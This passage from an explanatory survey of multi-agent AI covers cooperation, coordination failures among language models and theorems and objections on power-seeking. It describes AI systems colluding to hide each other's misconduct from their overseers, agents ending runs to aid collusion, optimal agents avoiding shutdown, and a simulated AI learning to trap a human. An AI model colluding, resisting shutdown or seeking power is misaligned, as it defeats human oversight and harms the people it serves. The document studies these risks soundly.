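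They also ran an experiment with eight programs playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. Transparency ranged from 0, where a program learned nothing about its opponent's identity, to 1, where it learned everything. A program cooperated if it assigned a high enough probability to facing an opponent it would want to cooperate with. When the required probability was 0.8 and programs received information about their opponents' behavior, mutual defection was the only equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared at 0.48. In simulations where more successful programs became more common, every population reached full cooperation. The jump was sharp partly because the set of programs was small and partly because of an assumption about pairings whose outcomes logic does not determine. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but the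 change did not happen at a single threshold.

Cooperation between programs is not always good for the people they serve. Suppose a company uses two AI systems to check each other's work. Each does better by reporting the other's misconduct, but both do better if neither reports than if both do. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation means that both stay silent, so two FairBots would reliably conceal each other's misconduct from the company. Levine warns about this danger.

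Duclaux and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, in which some agents ended their own runs to get information for others. This is evidence that AI agents can collude even when it puts them at some disadvantage, but not that they do so by reading code or finding proofs. The proposed remedy is to control what AI systems can learn about one another. This may conflict with efforts to make their workings easier for humans to understand, if other AI systems can use the same tools.

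### Changing the game without predicting it

People who delegate to AI agents can also benefit from commitments. Levine describes a proposal by Oesterheld and Conitzer for owners who would otherwise tell their agents to play a game as well as they can. The owners may not know how the agents will play, so they may not know whether new instructions would help. The proposal, called a safe Pareto improvement, is a change to the agents' actions or incentives that leaves no owner worse off, however the agents would have played the original game.

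Suppose two drones need the same rooftop charger, and each can descend or give way. If both descend, they collide and each owner loses 10. The owners agree to replace "descend" with "flash a light", and if only one drone flashes, it gets the charger. If both flash, neither gets it, and each owner loses only 1 from the delay. But the owners tell the drones to treat a double flash as a loss of 10.

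The drones act on the same payoffs as before. If they play games with the same structure in the same way, they will both flash exactly when they would have collided. Each owner then loses 1 instead of 10, and every other outcome is unchanged. The owners gain if a collision was likely and lose nothing if it was impossible, so they don't have to estimate its probability. If the owners told the drones the true loss from a double flash, the drones might flash more often, and an owner whose drone usually got the charger could end up worse off.

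The agreement works only if neither owner secretly lets its drone descend or tells it that a double flash does little harm. Each owner therefore needs to check the other drone's instructions, which is possible if the code is readable.

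## Why agents with the same goal can still fail to coordinate

Until now the two drones have had separate owners. Suppose one firm buys both and gives them the same utility function. They now play a common-payoff game, so neither can gain at the other's expense, and neither has any reason to lie or withhold its map corrections.

Having a common payoff is stricter than wanting the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI systems interact, contrasts two rivals who want the same prize with two teammates who win or lose it together. Only the teammates have a common payoff. People rarely meet this condition exactly, since even teammates may care who scores, but a developer can easily give many AI agents an identical goal.

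In a common-payoff game, the best combination of policies is always a Nash equilibrium. If one player could gain by changing its policy, every player would gain, so the combination would not have been the best. But the agents may still fail to reach it, because several combinations may be equally good, the agents may know different things, or the best combination may take too long to compute.

### Choosing a convention

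Driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but only if everyone does the same. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, study this problem in agents that have never met and cannot communicate beforehand. In their simplest example, you and a stranger each choose one of ten levers. You receive 1 if you choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers have no distinguishing marks, so you can only choose at random, and your expected payoff is 0.1.

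Now the payoff of one lever drops to 0.9. If you both choose at random among the other nine, you match with probability 1/9, so your expected payoff is about 0.11. If you both choose the 0.9 lever, you get 0.9 for certain, which leaves strangers much better off than before the reduction.

Self-play, the usual way to train agents for team games, does not account for this. A learning program controls both players and improves their policies together, so the pair settles on one of the nine better levers and earns 1. But a pair trained separately will probably settle on a different lever, and an agent from one pair will then fail when paired with an agent from the other. Self-play works well for chess because an equilibrium policy in a two-player game of pure conflict guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does. There is no such guarantee in a common-payoff game if the partner is following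 a different equilibrium.

Other-play changes what the agents train for. A symmetry φ is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves all the probabilities and rewards in the game unchanged. Swapping two levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, while swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Other-play chooses the pair of policies that maximises

E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))]

where J is the expected payoff and the average runs over all symmetries, with equal weight. Each agent therefore trains with a partner whose labels have been shuffled. If both policies choose lever 3, the shuffled partner lands on lever 3 only one time in nine. If both choose the 0.9 lever, no shuffle affects them.

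Hu and colleagues also argue that other-play is an equilibrium among designers, meaning that if one designer uses it, another cannot do better with a different training rule. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) considers their proof informal and restates the problem more precisely as choosing an algorithm to recommend to players who share no labels. One difficulty is that other-play can leave ties. If we add a lever that pays 1.8 half the time, it is as distinctive as the 0.9 lever and worth the same on average, so the other-play objective gives no reason to prefer either.

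People often share labels that help them coordinate. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both go to a famous landmark, an example of what the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Other-play ignores such clues because two separately built agents may interpret them differently.

### When the agents know different things

The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed team theory to study groups whose members share a goal but have different information. Before anyone observes anything, the team chooses a decision rule for each member that specifies an action for each possible observation. The best set of rules maximises the expected common payoff.

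For example, suppose a parcel is so heavy that both drones must lift it. Each drone sees only the weather over its own depot, which is clear half the time, independently of the weather at the other. The firm gains 4 if both fly in clear weather, loses 2 if both fly and either meets a storm, and loses 1 if only one flies. The best rule is for each drone to fly when its own weather is clear:

1/4 × 4 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.5

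If drone A can first tell drone B the weather at A's depot, B can choose to fly only when both depots are clear, which raises the expected payoff to 0.75. If B can also reply before A takes off, the expected payoff rises to 1. Each message is therefore worth 0.25, and the firm should pay less than that for it.

Both drones could also stay at home every day and earn 0. This is an equilibrium as well, because a drone that flew alone would lose 1. Radner found a class of problems, with smooth and strictly convex costs, in which a team can't get stuck this way. In these problems, if no member can improve the outcome alone, the team's rules are already the best available.

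Messages can also get lost. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that even a long exchange of confirmations may be a poor substitute for common knowledge. His argument is easiest to follow if we change the payoffs slightly. Each drone now gains 2 if both fly when there is a parcel. A drone loses 3 if it flies alone or when there is no parcel, and gets 0 if it stays at home. There is a parcel on 40% of days, and only A knows when. On those days A's radio automatically sends a message, B's radio confirms it, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost, so the radios send 100 on average.

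If there is no parcel, A stays at home. If B receives no message, there is almost certainly no parcel, so B stays too. Now suppose A knows about a parcel but gets no confirmation. Either its own message was lost, with probability 0.01, or B's reply was, with probability 0.99 × 0.01. The first is slightly more likely, so A thinks there is a 50.25% chance that B heard nothing and will stay. Flying then earns A at most

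0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 3 ≈ −0.51

A therefore stays. If B has received one message and nothing after it, A probably got no confirmation and will stay, so B stays too. The same argument applies to each further message, so neither drone flies even after 100 messages.

This depends on a small conflict of interest. When B flies alone, B loses 3 and A loses nothing, so A has no incentive to prevent it. If both drones instead care about the sum of their payoffs, there is an equilibrium in which A flies whenever there is a parcel and B flies whenever it has received a message. When A receives no confirmation, it expects 0.48 from flying and −1.49 from staying. In this equilibrium, the drones fail to coordinate only when the first message is lost. A common payoff therefore makes coordination possible without common knowledge, though never flying is still an equilibrium.

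Confirmations also cause some of the coordination failures. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) lets players choose whether to send messages, when sending one lowers their payoff. In one equilibrium, one player sends a single message, the other doesn't reply, and they coordinate whenever the message arrives. A drone that expects no reply doesn't treat silence as a sign that something went wrong. But in another equilibrium, the players ignore messages. *Faulty Communication* defends Rubinstein's conclusion, finding that it holds with more realistic timing and more than two players, and that it may hold even when players choose whether to communicate.

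### The cost of computing a joint plan

Finding the best rules for a team is also very hard. Suppose each drone has two possible observations and two possible actions at each step. Over five steps, a deterministic policy must specify an action for each of 31 observation histories, so each drone has 2³¹ possible policies, and two drones have about 5 × 10¹⁸ possible pairs of policies. Over ten steps, the number of pairs has 616 digits.

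A problem with many possible policies isn't necessarily hard. A single agent can summarise its whole history as a probability for each hidden state, as the delivery drone did after its camera reading, and plan from those probabilities. But a team member must also consider what the others have seen, because that determines what they will do.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, compare how hard it is for a computer to decide whether any set of policies earns at least a given total reward in a limited number of steps. For one agent that sees the state, this takes polynomial time. For one agent with partial observations, the known exact methods can take exponential time. For two or more agents that each have their own partial observations, the problem is NEXP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose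 proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and any exact algorithm will most likely take doubly exponential time in the worst case.

The proof turns a puzzle into a team game. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles can cover an enormous grid so that all neighbours match. In the game, chance picks two squares, each agent sees only one of them, and each names a tile for its square. The agents lose 1 if the tiles clash. Each agent makes only one real decision, but both must follow the same valid tiling of the entire grid to be sure of never losing. A planner who can find the best policies can therefore solve the puzzle.

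Planning is hard here even though one planner knows the whole problem and writes every agent's policy in advance, so the difficulty doesn't come from distrust. If the agents could share every observation instantly and without penalty, the planner could treat them as one agent, and the problem would become much easier. Even one-step team problems are NP-hard in general, though *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that Radner found an easy case, where some set of linear rules is optimal because the unknowns are normally distributed and the costs are quadratic. The hardness results describe the worst case, so a particular team may be easy to plan for, but a designer can't count on finding the best joint policy.

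### Teams that share one policy

Designers often train a single policy for all the agents and improve it in small steps until no small change helps. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) examines how good the resulting policy is.

Two identical taxis can each drive one group home or another group to work. The payoff is 2 if they make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip. If both follow a policy that chooses work with probability p, the expected payoff is

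1 + 2p(1 − p)

which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1.5. Assigning one trip to each taxi would earn 2, but a shared policy can't do that if nothing distinguishes the taxis. The coin toss is still a Nash equilibrium, since a taxi whose partner tosses a coin expects 1.5 whatever it does.

Emmons and colleagues prove that in every common-payoff game with interchangeable players, if no small change to the shared policy helps, then no single player can raise the payoff by any change, however large. To see why, suppose one player could raise it by switching to action a. Let every player shift a tiny probability δ towards a. The chance that exactly one player's action changes is roughly proportional to δ, while the chance that two or more change is roughly proportional to δ². For small enough δ, the gain from one player switching outweighs any harm from several switching at once, so a small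 change to the shared policy would have helped. A designer therefore has to change at least two agents at once to improve on a policy that no small shared change can improve.

The taxis' equilibrium is nevertheless unstable. If one taxi starts choosing work 60% of the time, the other does best by always going home, which raises the expected payoff to 1.6. But if two owners separately reprogram their taxis to go to work every time, the payoff falls to 1. Emmons and colleagues show that, except in certain games where players are indifferent in particular ways, a locally best shared policy is stable against small joint changes exactly when it doesn't randomise. In randomly generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, the best shared policy they could find was unstable in 36% to 60% of cases. It was always stable in games that gave the highest payoffs when players chose the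 same action.

Agents that share a policy can also do better by aiming for a reliable outcome than for the best one. Suppose ten robots earn 1 if all of them choose a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b and the rest choose c. With a shared policy, their best chance at the second arrangement is for each to choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise. This succeeds only 39% of the time, so they should all choose a.

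### When only one agent knows the goal

In an assistance game, the agents have the same goal but only one of them knows what it is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines it as a game in which a human and a robot are both rewarded according to the human's reward function, which only the human knows. If the robot learns that its owner likes coffee in the morning, it should make coffee for them without wanting any itself.

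*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives an example in which a human and a robot prepare a meal, but only the human knows the recipe. Soup needs tomatoes, onions and carrots, while salad needs tomatoes, lettuce and cucumber, and the robot considers the two meals equally likely. The human prepares one ingredient, then the robot prepares two. The right meal is worth 1, but the human finds tomatoes easiest to prepare, and choosing any other ingredient subtracts 0.1 for effort.

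A human who ignored the robot's uncertainty would always start with tomatoes, leaving the robot to guess the recipe for an expected payoff of 0.5. If the human instead starts with lettuce for salad or onions for soup, the robot can tell which meal to make and the payoff is 0.9, so wanting the meal gives the human a reason to teach the robot.

The two could do better still, averaging 0.95, if they both understood that tomatoes mean soup and lettuce means salad. But the reverse convention would work equally well, and if each adopts a different one, they average only 0.45. Strangers should therefore start with a distinctive ingredient, for the same reason they should pull the 0.9 lever.

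Coordination also depends on whether the robot expects the human to teach it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a literal human, who acts without trying to inform the robot, with a pedagogic human, who takes account of how a literal robot will interpret each action. A literal robot, which doesn't expect teaching, is the best partner for a literal human, and a pedagogic human is the best partner for a literal robot. So a literal robot with a pedagogic human does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching with a literal human. Realistic goals are much more varied than two recipes. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies assistance games to a Minecraft-like task with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

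### Miscoordination between AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "miscoordination" for any case where agents with a clear common objective fall short of the best outcome. In its driving experiment, researchers fine-tuned one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 to pull right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The researchers deliberately chose conflicting conventions, so the result shows how badly a clash can disrupt coordination but doesn't estimate how often clashes will happen.

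According to the survey, such failures should become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. If agents with the same goal can talk, one can announce its action and the others can follow. Talking doesn't help when they have only a split second to act or don't realise there is something to agree on.

More recent experiments have had mixed results. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on nine small coordination tasks and told them to aim for high scores with independently built partners. In one task, Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. Both players gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can signal by turning a light on or off without losing points, give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal, or quit for 1 point. Bob can also decline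 to guess, for 0.5 points. When the players are strangers with no agreed meaning for the light, Alice should remove the wall, which guarantees a score of 5.

Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged in its reasoning that nothing favored either convention, then used "on" for "cat" anyway. Its partner, GPT-5.2, took "on" to mean "dog". Playing as Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When told that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, and otherwise turned the light on for both animals, which gave Bob no information.

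Hayler and colleagues also had models write programs to play a version of the lever game. One lever had the highest payoff, 1.01, and another had a big red arrow. Either lever could serve as a convention, but the models didn't all choose the same one. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff.

Greater capability didn't reliably help. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the best policy in the cat-and-dog game, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Longer reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 remove the wall more often, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

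Even copies of one model can fail to coordinate. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) tested copies that knew they were playing copies but could not communicate. In most two-player games, several models scored above a Nash equilibrium baseline, especially when they had to choose the same action. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, scored below the baseline when they had to choose different actions, as the taxis do. In larger teams choosing among three actions, most models scored below the baseline. Model size did not predict success.

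Some of the successes may also be fragile. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) found that models in simple coordination games mostly picked whichever option came first in the prompt. This works only if everyone sees the options in the same order.

Teams of agents can fail at longer tasks even when they can talk. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), teams earned about 6% of the total score at all three difficulty levels. On construction tasks, which required agents to gather resources, meet at one site and build at the same moment, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 7% of the available reward and every other model earned at most 2%. These tasks are also hard in other ways, so poor coordination may not explain the whole shortfall. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues that classified the causes of failures in seven multi-agent systems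 across more than 200 tasks. About 37% of failures came from agents working at cross-purposes, and about 42% came from how the task or the agents' roles were specified.

Hayler and colleagues tried a remedy similar to other-play. They gave every model the same short instruction to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention or assignment of roles. In the cat-and-dog game, the models then consistently removed the wall. Failure rates fell in six of the nine tasks for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, though the instruction helped much less when the models wrote programs to play for them. It also made the models too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention as they played, and they kept choosing the safe option instead.

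## Partly aligned agents and the pursuit of power

Most agents that share a world have partly aligned goals, somewhere between identical and opposite. The two rival drones would both gain from better maps, but each would rather receive corrections than send them. To predict how such agents will treat each other, we need a measure of how far their goals agree. We also need to know whether agents with unrelated goals will compete for the same means, such as a rooftop charger.

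### The common and opposed parts of a game

The computer scientist Adam Kalai and the game theorist Ehud Kalai write any two-player game as the sum of two simpler ones. Suppose an outcome pays a to drone A and b to drone B. Then

a = (a + b)/2 + (a − b)/2

b = (a + b)/2 − (a − b)/2

The common part gives both drones (a + b)/2, so it is a common-payoff game. The opposed part gives A (a − b)/2 and takes the same amount from B, so one drone gains only what the other loses. The drones' Prisoner's Dilemma splits as follows.

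| Outcome | Payoffs (A, B) | Common part (each) | Opposed part (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both send | 3, 3 | 3 | 0, 0 |
| A sends, B withholds | 0, 5 | 2.5 | −2.5, 2.5 |
| A withholds, B sends | 5, 0 | 2.5 | 2.5, −2.5 |
| Both withhold | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 |

In the common part, withholding loses A 0.5 if B sends and 1.5 if B withholds. In the opposed part, withholding gains A 2.5 whatever B does. The gain is always larger than the loss, so withholding is A's dominant strategy.

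Kalai and Kalai use the split to propose a settlement. Each player should get the best payoff available in the common part, plus or minus what it could expect from the opposed part if both played that part well. The players choose the outcome with the largest total, and if necessary one pays the other so that each ends up with its settlement amount. For the drones, this means both send, both get 3, and neither pays.

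The settlement only makes sense if the players can transfer payoffs, as they can with money. The split measures alignment only if we know how much a unit of A's utility counts relative to a unit of B's. For example, multiplying B's payoffs by 10 doesn't change B's preferences, but the common part is then highest, at 25, when A sends and B withholds.

The correlation between the two agents' payoffs doesn't depend on their units. It is 1 when the payoffs rise and fall together in exact proportion, and −1 when one rises exactly as the other falls. With the four outcomes in the table weighted equally, it is about −0.69.

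However, the correlation doesn't depend on which actions lead to which payoffs. Suppose we swap two entries in the table, so that the drones get 1 each if both send and 3 each if both withhold. The correlation is still −0.69 because the list of payoffs is the same. Withholding is still dominant, but the drones now get 3 each when both withhold, so there is no longer a dilemma.

Correlation can also be high when the agents disagree about the outcome that one of them will choose. Suppose a robot assigns 100 outcomes the values 1 to 100. Its owner assigns the same values, except for a 0 to the robot's favorite. The correlation is 0.94, yet a robot that can choose freely will pick the outcome its owner likes least.

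### How many messages agreement takes

Agents may also disagree about how well an outcome would serve a goal they share. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how many messages they need to exchange to reach agreement. Each task has D possible states and a function f that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. A human and an AI start with different priors over the states and different information about them. They take turns sending messages, such as their current estimates of the expected value of f. They agree when, with probability above 1 − δ, their estimates differ by at most ε.

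The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already shown that two agents with the same prior need at most about 1/(δε²) messages, however many states there are. Nayebi drops the common prior, since an AI system can't be expected to start with the same beliefs as every person it works with. For two agents and one task, his upper bound is proportional to

D + 1/(ε²δ²)

so it grows with the number of states. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe a task, D is over a billion. For M tasks and N agents, the bound is proportional to

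MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

Doubling the number of agents multiplies the first term by 4 and the second by 128.

Nayebi also gives a lower bound on how long agreement takes, from which he concludes that no method can speed it up when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. These results assume that agents have unlimited computing power. With limited computing power and noisy messages, agents can still agree, but his bounds become exponentially worse. He suggests looking for ways to avoid the huge space of states, which the structure of a particular task may allow.

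Agreement here means agreement about an estimate. Two drones could agree perfectly on how much a charger would help each of them and still both want it. The bounds therefore describe one obstacle to alignment, which remains even when everyone is honest and wants to cooperate.

### A formal measure of power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 for the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some means help with a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a charger is useful to a drone whether the drone delivers pizzas or photographs roofs. The means usually cited are survival, resources and information, all of which give an agent power, the ability to achieve its goals.

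Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turn this idea into mathematics. Their agent always sees which of finitely many states it is in, and each state has a reward. Let V*(s, γ) be the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get starting from state s. The power of the state is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E averages over many possible reward functions R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent receives the current state's reward whatever it does next. The factor in front turns a discounted total into an average reward per step.

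Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A drone that has been permanently switched off stays in one state, whose reward averages 1/2, so its POWER is 1/2. A drone that can stay on either of two rooftops, or move between them in one step, will go to the one with the higher reward and stay there. The higher of the two rewards averages 2/3, so this drone's POWER is 2/3. With n rooftops, all one step apart, its POWER is n/(n + 1).

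These values depend on the distribution of rewards. If we were certain that the agent received a reward only for being off, the off state would have the highest possible POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore prove a result that holds for most ways of assigning rewards.

Suppose a drone can either switch itself off forever or fly to a district where it can settle on either of two rooftops. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so the flight doesn't affect its choice. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the off state and the two rooftops. Switching off is optimal in the two assignments that give the off state a reward of 3, and flying is optimal in the other four. With 99 rooftops and 100 different rewards, flying is optimal for 99% of the assignments.

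The general theorem compares two actions that lead to separate parts of the environment. If the options after the first action include a copy of the options after the second, with the states relabelled, the first action is optimal for at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards. This holds for any starting rewards. By a similar theorem, a state with more options has at least as much POWER for most shuffles. Models usually represent shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so in this sense most reward functions favor avoiding it.

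The theorems cover optimal policies in a finite environment that the agent fully observes. Training may not produce such a policy, and Turner and colleagues leave the extension to trained systems for later work. Turner and colleagues also count every shuffle of the rewards equally, so "most reward functions" means "probably" only if the process that gives an agent its goals is about as likely to produce one shuffle as another.

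### When one agent's power limits another's

With more than one agent, an agent's power also depends on what the others do. In a project supervised by Turner, Stavrianos defines a player's power as the most it could expect to earn against the other players' current strategies, averaged over the goals it might have. He proves that in a constant-sum game, where the payoffs always add up to the same number, the players' powers add up to at least that number. The two totals are equal exactly when the players are in a Nash equilibrium.

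Matching pennies shows why. Player A wins if the two pennies match, B wins if they differ, and the winner gets 1 and the loser 0. Suppose both players always show heads. A earns 1, and B could also earn 1 by switching to tails, so their powers add up to 2. If both choose at random, neither can expect more than 1/2, and the sum falls to 1. As players make fewer mistakes, their opponents have fewer to exploit and so lose power.

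Stavrianos suspects that when all players have identical payoffs, they can all have maximum power at the same time. This can be true only if they have also solved their coordination problem. In the game with ten identical levers, if your partner chooses at random, your power is 0.1, however much you both want to match.

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, study the cases in between with simulations. Two agents move around a grid. H stands for a human, and A for a powerful AI that learns much faster. The procedure is as follows:

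1. Draw a reward function for each agent. It gives a reward between 0 and 1 to every joint state, meaning every pair of positions the two agents can occupy.
2. Let H learn the best policy for its rewards while A moves at random.
3. Fix H's policy, and let A learn the best response to it.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of reward functions, and average what each agent can expect to earn from each joint state.

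The averages, scaled as before, are the agents' POWER. H learned its policy before A learned anything, so H's POWER measures how well that policy works in a world that A, a much faster learner, has changed.

The simulations separate two kinds of alignment. The agents' final goals are aligned if their rewards are correlated. Their instrumental goals are aligned if their POWER is correlated across joint states, so that when one agent is in a position to achieve many goals, the other tends to be as well.

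The first world was a three-by-three grid with 81 joint states. When the agents had identical rewards, their POWER was also identical. H had slightly more POWER with A in the center and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), since A was the better player and had the same rewards. When the rewards were independent, the correlation between the agents' POWER was about −0.5, so their instrumental goals conflicted even though their final goals were unrelated. H then had the most POWER when it was in the center and A was in a corner.

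To study partial alignment, the experimenters gave the agents identical rewards with probability β and independent ones otherwise, so the correlation between their rewards was β. As β rose, the POWER correlation rose smoothly from negative values and reached zero at a β of about 0.2. So in this world, slight agreement about final goals didn't prevent conflict over positions. The 0.2 figure depends on this way of mixing identical and independent rewards.

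The agents conflict even though they can pass through each other, because each agent's reward depends on both positions. Every move by A therefore changes the rewards within H's reach. If each agent cared only about its own position, the POWER correlation in this world would be zero. The experiment shows that agents with unrelated goals can conflict when each one's actions affect what the other cares about, not that they always do.

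Harris and Suo then moved the agents to a maze with 31 cells and gave them independent rewards throughout. They also tried forbidding the agents from occupying the same cell, which let one block the other. The POWER correlations were as follows:

| Discount factor | Agents can overlap | Agents can block each other |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (short-sighted) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| 0.99 (far-sighted) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

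Blocking reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. When they stand next to each other, each blocks one of the other's next moves, so both have less POWER and do better by keeping apart.

Blocking made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and A had the most POWER, and H unusually little, when H was inside it and A was two steps from a cell where it could shut H in. Harris and Suo found that this advantage appeared fairly suddenly as they raised the discount factor above 0.9. The option to trap H became valuable once A's planning gave enough weight to the distant future, although nobody had programmed A to trap H.

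These worlds are small, and the human in them is unusually helpless. A real person who saw the AI approaching the mouth of the corridor could leave, but H leaves only if its old policy happens to take it out.

### Objections to instrumental convergence

Suppose that power really is useful for most goals. It is a much larger step to conclude that advanced AI systems will take control from humanity. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

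- Power would help an agent achieve its goals, for a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

He mainly disputes the steps from each claim to the next. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may value power and still refuse to seek it when doing so would badly damage its other goals. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but Turner and colleagues mostly prove theorems about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others.

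Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe an agent clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. This objection is weakened by the fact that an agent can understand a moral reason without caring about it, and Thorstad himself treats understanding and motivation as separate questions. He is right, though, that the theorems give no reason to expect an agent that doesn't care.

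Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) adds an objection to the way the theorems count options. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favor entering it. Designers could then make AI systems safe by offering them Dreamland. If we reply that a sensible agent would see all these states as equivalent to being switched off, we give up counting states, which was the basis for expecting the agent to avoid shutdown.

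The rooftop example has the same weakness. Its result depends on how finely the modeller divides the world into states. If we describe the off state as three distinct states, the drone should switch itself off for three fifths of the reward assignments instead of one third.

A drone whose goal is to deliver pizzas still has a good reason to stay out of Dreamland, since it can't deliver anything from there. But that reason depends on its goal. The Dreamland example therefore refutes the argument from counting, but not an argument that starts with the kinds of goals people are likely to give AI systems.

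Thorstad's other new objection is that we can learn little about a particular agent from facts about shuffled goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of possible crimes increases the number of bad shuffles without making him any more dangerous. Similarly, training doesn't pick an AI system's goals by shuffling rewards at random.

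This is the most damaging objection to using the theorems as a forecast, because it challenges the inference from what holds for "most" possible goals to what is "likely". The theorems are still a reason for designers not to rely on luck. If only a small share of possible goals would make an agent accept shutdown, training has to deliberately instill one of those goals.

Thorstad thinks that training can probably align systems closely enough. He grants that systems sometimes learn the wrong goal, like one that learned to collect keys when it should have opened chests, but points out that such examples often involve very simple systems. He also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumors to speed up a search for a cure for cancer, and it said no for the right reasons. Its answer is some evidence that language models understand what people mean by an instruction,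 but weak evidence about what a system would do when acting in the world rather than answering a hypothetical question.

### What can be proved about unknown goals

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the thesis. Tarsney considers an expected-utility maximiser with a finite number of choices to make, without using the states and discounted rewards of Turner and colleagues. We know only that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is as likely to favor one outcome as another. On this account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over outcomes.

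Suppose one position offers every lottery that another offers, and at least one more. Whatever the agent wants, it can do at least as well in the first position, and for some utility functions it can do strictly better. Tarsney proves that an agent that picks at random when the two are equally good is more likely than not to choose the position with more lotteries. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, so that the agent can shift a little more probability towards any outcome it likes, it will almost certainly choose that position.

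This supports the usual examples. If a surviving agent can always do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed, then surviving never narrows its options. Free information never narrows them either, because the agent can ignore it.

Real choices usually open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can settle every such case. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

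An agent that is easy to please values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. It expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please values only one outcome at 1, and expects 1/3 from the first position and 1/2 from the second. We can't say which position an unknown agent would probably choose without knowing which kind is more common.

So Tarsney largely accepts Thorstad's first claim, but accepts the second only where one position clearly offers more than another. He expects this to matter most for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with such power, so the agent would seek it unless the attempt had serious downsides or the agent already expected to do well without it. The thesis is much less predictive in a world where many agents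 keep each other in check.

His results also assume that agents maximise expected utility, which is disputed, and he does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. The results do not prove Thorstad's third claim, since an agent whose goals include human welfare might use great power well or decline to seize it.

One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of another's. Tarsney imagines some friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that they would go along with anyone who suggested something else. So each of them has absolute power over the toppings at the same time. If they wanted different things and refused to give way, one could have that power only if the others lacked it.

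## When a group of agents counts as one agent

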